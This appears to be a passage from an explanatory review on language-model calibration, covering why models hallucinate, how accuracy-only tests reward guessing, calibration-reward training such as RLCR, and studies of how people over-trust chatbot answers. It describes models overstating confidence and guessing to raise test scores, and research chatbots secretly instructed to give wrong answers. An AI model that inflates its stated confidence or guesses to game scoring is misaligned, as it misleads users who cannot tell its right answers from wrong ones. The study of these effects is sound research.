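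The guarantee is also an average over many sets of past questions. With a single set of 99, the actual coverage will typically be within about three points of 90%, but with a set of nine it will often be off by nine points or more.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for each question, or even for each type of question. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which 90% ranges contained 91.2% of the true values overall, but only 73.5% in the quarter of cases with the highest predictions. Ranges for the other cases were wider than they needed to be. Calculating a separate correction for each quarter raised coverage in the top quarter to 92.5%.

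Language models probably also need separate corrections for answers of different sizes. In QuantSightBench, most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Since nobody knows the true value in advance, a developer would have to group questions by the size of the model's estimate, and would need enough past questions in each group to calculate a correction.

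## How scoring and training make models overstate or admit doubt

Language models overstate their confidence partly because developers train and test them in ways that reward it. Most tests give a wrong answer the same mark as "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A different scoring rule can reward admitting doubt. When researchers train models on such a rule, the models' stated confidence comes much closer to their accuracy, though the improvement is smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

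### Facts that appear only once

Some false answers originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

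A model can learn to spell from general patterns in text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so reading about other people won't reveal when Adam Kalai was born. If the date isn't in the training text, the model's best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and his colleagues use Good-Turing estimation, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. The reasoning is that if you remove a random item from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive, it will be new only if nothing else in the sample matches it, meaning it appeared just once.

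Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will give dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. So after this stage of training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

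The general proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a judge who sees a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and has to say which are true. Any language model can do this job if it accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × its error rate as a judge − (valid responses / false responses) − δ

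For birthdays the model has never seen, judging is no better than chance, so the first term is 2 × 50%, or 100%. The second is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is a kind of calibration error in the model's probabilities for text, which are separate from any confidence it states. It compares how often real text and the model's own text score above the judge's cut-off. Training on text prediction keeps δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities would improve the predictions.

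A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because the model would learn how often writers admit ignorance, not which facts it doesn't know itself.

The theory leaves some errors unexplained. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real titles are usually mentioned many times. Kalai and his colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version separates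 valid statements from errors directly, but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so real error rates may be higher.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests discourage such training, because developers choose their data, methods and models partly by test scores. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

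If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering and 0 by declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which adds up over thousands of questions.

The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions as written, then again with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

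| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and got slightly more right than o4-mini. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Declining those questions had therefore lost it few right answers. But even when GPT-5-mini was free to decline, more of its answers were wrong than right.

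### Putting a price on wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model should therefore answer only when it is more than t confident. For a model that is 60% sure:

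| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for an error at t = 0.75 as 2. Giving 75% credit for declining, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same choice and may be easier to explain.

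Examiners have long penalised people for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams do, and the American SAT used to. For language models, Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric", and that mainstream tests adopt such penalties instead of leaving them to specialised tests of hallucination.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could kill someone. Unless the test states the penalty, a model has to guess how cautious the tester wants it to be. Stating it also lets a tester vary the penalty and see whether the same model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. This measures calibration without requiring the model to state a percentage.

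The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only | Errors cost 1, not stated | Errors cost 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
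| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score when a point was deducted for each error. The penalty itself explains this reversal, since the check helped whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped on its own, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check.

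The paper also reports that the check improves accuracy when the model is told that errors carry no penalty. That comparison is less convincing because the model there picked the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer, which is a different method.

All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, every model scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

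This is good evidence that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile. It is less clear whether new scoring would change how companies train their models. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already subtract wrong answers from right ones. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that follows stated penalties perfectly could still guess too much in ordinary conversation, as Kalai and his colleagues acknowledge.

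### What post-training does to calibration

A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated before post-training, at least on multiple-choice questions. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a person or program rewards some of the model's answers, and the training makes similar answers more likely.

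Training that rewards right answers can damage a model's calibration. Suppose the evidence gives four options a 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% chance of being right. A model that chooses the options at those rates will be right 42% of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), while one that always chooses the first will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the first option's token probability towards 100%, even if the model learns nothing new about the question. This may be partly why Kadavath and colleagues had to pull one assistant's probabilities back from the extremes.

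Developers also reward answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer confident wording, this will teach models to sound sure. This is plausible, because people often favour confident advisers whose claims they can't check, but the evidence is less direct than for the effect of scoring. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, including one on training with human feedback. Rewarding correctness alone can have the same result, so overconfidence after training doesn't prove that raters caused it. Human feedback has also made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

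Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for correctness alone. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Training raised its accuracy from 40% to 63%, but afterwards its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). Its Brier score was 0.37, the same as a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time and being wrong 37% of the time.

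The model's ECE nevertheless fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because its accuracy rose closer to its inflated confidence. On six other question sets, where training barely changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then added a Brier penalty to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards".

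If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so a model, like a human forecaster, minimises it by stating the true probability. Subtracting the penalty from p, the expected points for a right answer, gives

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it gives its confidence as 60%, 0.27 if it gives 90% and 0.20 if it gives 100%. A model that gives its true chance of being right, p, scores p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

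RLCR has to include points for right answers because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Under RLCR that answer earns nothing, while an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p as its confidence.

Other scoring rules can fail this test, even if they reward honest confidence. The logarithmic rule subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an honest model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 points. It would score higher, at 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

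The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems. "New" means question sets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
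| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But on new questions, about half of the calibration error remained, and the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. The reward seems to matter much more than this analysis. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write the analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened the output by more than half.

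### Later training methods

In theory, training a model to state its confidence honestly does not reduce its accuracy, but in practice it can. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three small models on mathematics and found that RLCR lowered the accuracy of one, a version of Llama, by about seven points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

In the paper's own method, RL-ARC, the model gives two confidence figures, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses points when the two figures differ. If the answer is wrong, it loses extra points for confidence in its reasoning. The table gives the results for the Llama model on six mathematics tests and six tests of other kinds.

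| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 0.63 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and was better calibrated on both kinds of test. But its extra penalties mean that the reward no longer favours complete honesty. If both penalties have weight λ, the best confidence to state for an answer with probability p is

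p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is below p unless p is 0 or 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing confidence down across the board. That helps an overconfident model, but it could make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Training can also fail because a model rarely states low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so a model that almost never says "30%" has little chance to learn when it should. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. On the harder of two mathematics tests, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, which is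 another example of the hard-easy effect. Lee and Lee found a higher AUROC after training the same model with RLCR, so the outcome seems to depend on the training data or settings.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They have it attempt each question 50 times, then give each attempt a target halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 or 0). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, right attempts get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model learns to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. They use equal numbers of examples for each target. Across 16 tests, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

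*CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that state their confidence both before and after reasoning. When the researchers trained everything at once, the estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a few values and stayed there. The problem went away when they trained those estimates first.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes training a model so that, when it answers the same question repeatedly, the share of answers with the same meaning matches how often they are right. The method doesn't use stated confidence, because a model may state different confidence in answers that mean the same thing. It lowered average ECE by up to 57% compared with the untrained models, and it also helped on new sets of questions. A user would have to ask the same question several times to learn how sure the model is.

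### Declining too often, and answering at length

A model that has learned to admit doubt may become too cautious to be useful. Suppose it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, and declines them all because its threshold is 75%. The user avoids 30 wrong answers but loses 70 right ones. Declining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for drug doses, but probably not for someone who wants a few leads to check. No single threshold suits both uses, so training a model to one fixed level of caution will frustrate some users.

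Users may also prefer a confident answer, and a company that depends on their approval has a reason to provide one. But people accept probabilities from human advisers who otherwise sound sure of themselves, so admitting doubt need not put users off if the wording is natural. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which is honest but sounds absurd.

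The results are also hard to extend to longer answers. Damani's group and Lee and Lee mostly used tests with short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and even ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, have only about a 60% chance of all being right. A model could truthfully state 60% confidence in a biography with ten such claims, but the reader still wouldn't know which ones to check. Rewarding calibration in longer text would mean checking and scoring each claim separately. The reward would also have to account for omissions, since the model could otherwise avoid errors by including only the best-known facts.

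## How far users believe AI answers

Users often believe a chatbot's answers more than they should, mainly because they can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In experiments where the chatbot was nearly always wrong, people who could consult it almost stopped saying "I don't know" and became far more confident. Trust in AI is usually less foolish than these experiments suggest, because following a system that is usually right may be the best a user can do. But many people also followed an assistant they had just seen make four mistakes in a row.

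### What people learn from an explanation

A chatbot user sees the model's text but not its token probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information the user misses. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers recorded each model's internal confidence, using the token probability of the chosen option for multiple choice and the true-or-false method for trivia. Then 122 people read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

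This gave two confidence figures for the same answers, the models' internal confidence and people's estimates. Internal confidence had a much lower ECE, a difference the researchers call the "calibration gap". There was also a "discrimination gap". Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 for people's estimates, which is not far above guessing. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers.

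On multiple choice, people's estimates were mostly too high, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of internal confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than usual and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally overestimate these models' accuracy. Such overestimation can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the average level of confidence.

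In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or missing. Surer wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence in the answer. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

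Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were much better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This is a simulation, because no participant saw matched wording throughout. Real users might benefit more, since they could learn over time that the wording reflects the model's confidence.

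Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user knows more about the question than the model or can look up the answer.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

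People who doubt an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text was unlikely to mention, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered these questions wrong.

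In one experiment, 310 people could answer or decline each question. Those without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%. In the three largest experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
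|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of any payment (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown, frequent reminders of any payment (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up right answers they would otherwise have found, because replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer from the AI would not have lowered accuracy.

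Only the first experiment in the table measured confidence. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 30% without AI and 76% with it. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about two percentage points without AI and about 66 with it.

When people could choose whether to consult the AI, payment reduced how often they did so, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. It also raised the accuracy of people with AI by five to seven points. They may have thought harder or looked up some answers, which the researchers did not track. But payment did little to restore "I don't know" responses, even though answers with less than a 50% chance of being right lose money on average. In the first experiment in the table, the figures imply that people lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and 8 cents without it, whereas they would have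 lost nothing by declining every question.

### A chatbot that is right half the time

Testing whether people treat good advice differently from bad requires an AI that gives both. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and let 238 of them consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

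These percentages overstate how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Participants did not record an answer before seeing its advice, and many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. A comparison with the 121 people who had no chatbot is more informative. They got 45.8% right, while people with access got 71.0% right on problems where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

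Right advice therefore helped more than wrong advice hurt. With equal numbers of each, people with access would get about 51% right, better than people working alone. If people treated a chatbot the same way however reliable it was, and it was right on a share *a* of the problems, their accuracy would be

accuracy = 0.710a + 0.315(1 − a)

This is above 45.8% when *a* is greater than about 36%, so even a fairly poor chatbot would raise average accuracy.

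Access to AI advice does not necessarily improve calibration. People with access were 77% confident on average and overconfident by about 26 percentage points, compared with 65% and about 20 points for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

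### Learning from an assistant's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of feedback when participants were not paid for accuracy. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

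In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% accepted the final advice of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% accepted the final advice of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment, with 420 people, was a harder test of the assistant's influence. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

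| Earlier advice | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

People learned which assistant to trust when they got feedback. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had been right until then persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human speakers also lose credibility for confident mistakes mainly when listeners can see the results.

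People noticed some of the errors without feedback. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with participants who got no feedback, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had resisted wrong answers were no warier of the assistant in the last conversation. Even with feedback, people can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice. Participants in the first experiment rated the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most accepted its final answer. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour with human advisers.

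The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, 83% of people ended up agreeing with the chatbot and 65% with a human. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not reliable.

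The human advisers were other participants, who often had to argue against their own view, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. So the result doesn't mean that people would trust a chatbot over a human expert. Even in the first conversation, when the chatbot disagreed with people, 83% accepted its answer, compared with 50% for a human. People later trusted the chatbot less when they saw evidence of mistakes.

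### When deference is reasonable

One objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. For someone used to such models, 76% could be a fair estimate of how often a chatbot is right about films. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they also say it is "not inherently irrational".

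Even the 67% who gave up a correct answer in the study by Jones and colleagues may have made a sensible bet. Across the study, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The assistant had just been right four times out of four. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, that record implies a 5/6 chance that it will be right next time. On a two-choice question where the two disagree, exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the assistant are

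(5/6 × 0.45) / (1/6 × 0.55) ≈ 4 to 1

The same reasoning can't excuse people who followed an assistant after watching it fail four times. They would have done better to choose the opposite answer.

How much a user gains from judging advice carefully depends on how accurate the user and the assistant are. Suppose a user is right 40% of the time and an assistant 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 32, only the assistant on 48, only the user on 8, and neither on 12. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the user's final accuracy:

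accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − w) + (1 − p)qr

Here p is the user's accuracy when working alone and q is the assistant's accuracy. When the two disagree, the user accepts a share r of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice. In this example, the user's accuracy with the assistant's advice is 0.32 + 0.08(1 − w) + 0.48r.

| What the user does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
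|---|---|
| Rejects all advice | 40 |
| Accepts half of it at random | 60 |
| Accepts 63% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 66 |
| Accepts all advice | 80 |
| Accepts all right advice and no wrong advice | 88 |

Accepting all the advice doubles the user's score, and perfect judgment adds only eight more right answers. A user with poor judgment scores 66, which is worse than accepting everything. This user separates right advice from wrong about as weakly as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study (an AUROC of 0.59, assuming bell curves) and rejects half of the wrong advice, which avoids four errors but loses 18 right answers. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) makes the same point about a computer aid that is right 70% of the time. If a user accepts its advice half the time and is right 40% of the time otherwise, overall accuracy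 drops to 55%.

Good judgment matters much more when errors are heavily penalised and the user can decline to answer. Out of 100 questions, a user who accepts every AI answer gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who could recognise every wrong answer would get 88 right and decline the 12 that neither the user nor the assistant knows. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the first user scores 60; if an error loses nine, that falls to −100. The second user scores 88 in both cases. The disappearance of "I don't know" therefore matters even if the assistant is usually right.

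People sometimes defer too little to AI. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When they disagreed with people, people accepted right advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. In 100 typical cases, people and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. People's final choices were right in roughly 17 or 18 of the 34, but they would have been right in about 21 if they had accepted all the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, also found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

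The form of the advice may explain much of the difference. The systems in those ten sets of data gave only a verdict or a probability, whereas a chatbot gives arguments for its answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded 42% of people and one-line hints persuaded 17%, although both recommended the same kind of wrong answer.

Berger and colleagues propose a method in which a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Nobody has to judge the AI's advice. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. If the two people were each right 40% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the method would get only about 54% of answers right.

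In the formula, accepting all advice beats rejecting it all whenever q is greater than p. A user therefore needs to know whether the assistant is more accurate than they are on that kind of question, and its overall accuracy may not show this. If four-fifths of questions are common and the rest obscure, an assistant that is right 80% of the time overall might get 95% of the common ones right but only 20% of the obscure ones. A user who is right 40% of the time on both kinds would get 80 out of 100 by always accepting the assistant's answers, and 84 by accepting them only on common questions and answering the obscure ones themselves. Recognising that a question is obscure, such as one about the colour of a turtle in a little-known film, is probably easier than spotting a wrong answer to it.

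## Which displays of confidence and sources help users

Few displays of confidence or sources help users much. The best evidence is for first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") and links to real sources, but users still accept many wrong answers with these. Labels and percentages have had small effects, and in one experiment, colouring doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often.

### The test a display must pass

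A useful display makes users reject more wrong answers without making them reject as many right ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and users accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After the developer adds a warning, users accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Users' final score |
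|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Warning | 64 | 12 | 76 |

The warning halves overreliance, since users accept 8 wrong answers instead of 16. But it also costs them 8 right answers, so their decisions are no better. In general,

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × w − q × r

where q is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, w is the rise in the share of wrong answers that users reject, and r is the rise in the share of right answers that they reject. A display therefore helps only if q is below w / (w + r). Here w is 40 points and r is 10, so the limit is 80%.

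This affects how to read the research, because most of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong half the time. The same warning would raise accuracy from 55% to 70% with such an AI, but lower it by 7.5 points in a product that is right 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that someone who rejects a wrong answer then picks the right one, as on a yes-or-no question. On an open question, users may replace one wrong answer with another, so a display has to do better than the formula requires. If errors are very harmful and users can decline to answer, a display that falls short of the formula's requirement may still be worth having.

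### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the questions correctly. Everyone could use any other source. For two groups, half of the replies began with an expression of doubt, in first-person wording for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal wording for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like").

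| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, users agreed with it less and their accuracy rose by about nine points, without taking them more time. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, which could be due to chance. People without AI did best because the AI was wrong so often. Seeing its replies raised accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 when it was wrong. At those rates, access would have helped if the AI had been right more than about 75% of the time.

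The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped, apparently by making people more careful. On replies with first-person doubt, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 23% on the other replies.

An exploratory analysis compared replies with and without doubt within each group. First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") cut users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). By those figures, it should help on answers that have less than about a 74% chance of being right. Impersonal doubt cut accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when the AI was wrong, which lowers the threshold to about 57%. These thresholds are rough, with just over 90 people in each group, but they suggest that a product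 should say "I'm not sure" only when its answer is doubtful.

The two wordings may have had different effects because people explained them differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. The impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. A few participants thought the doubt was there to protect the company from liability, which would give them little reason to check anything.

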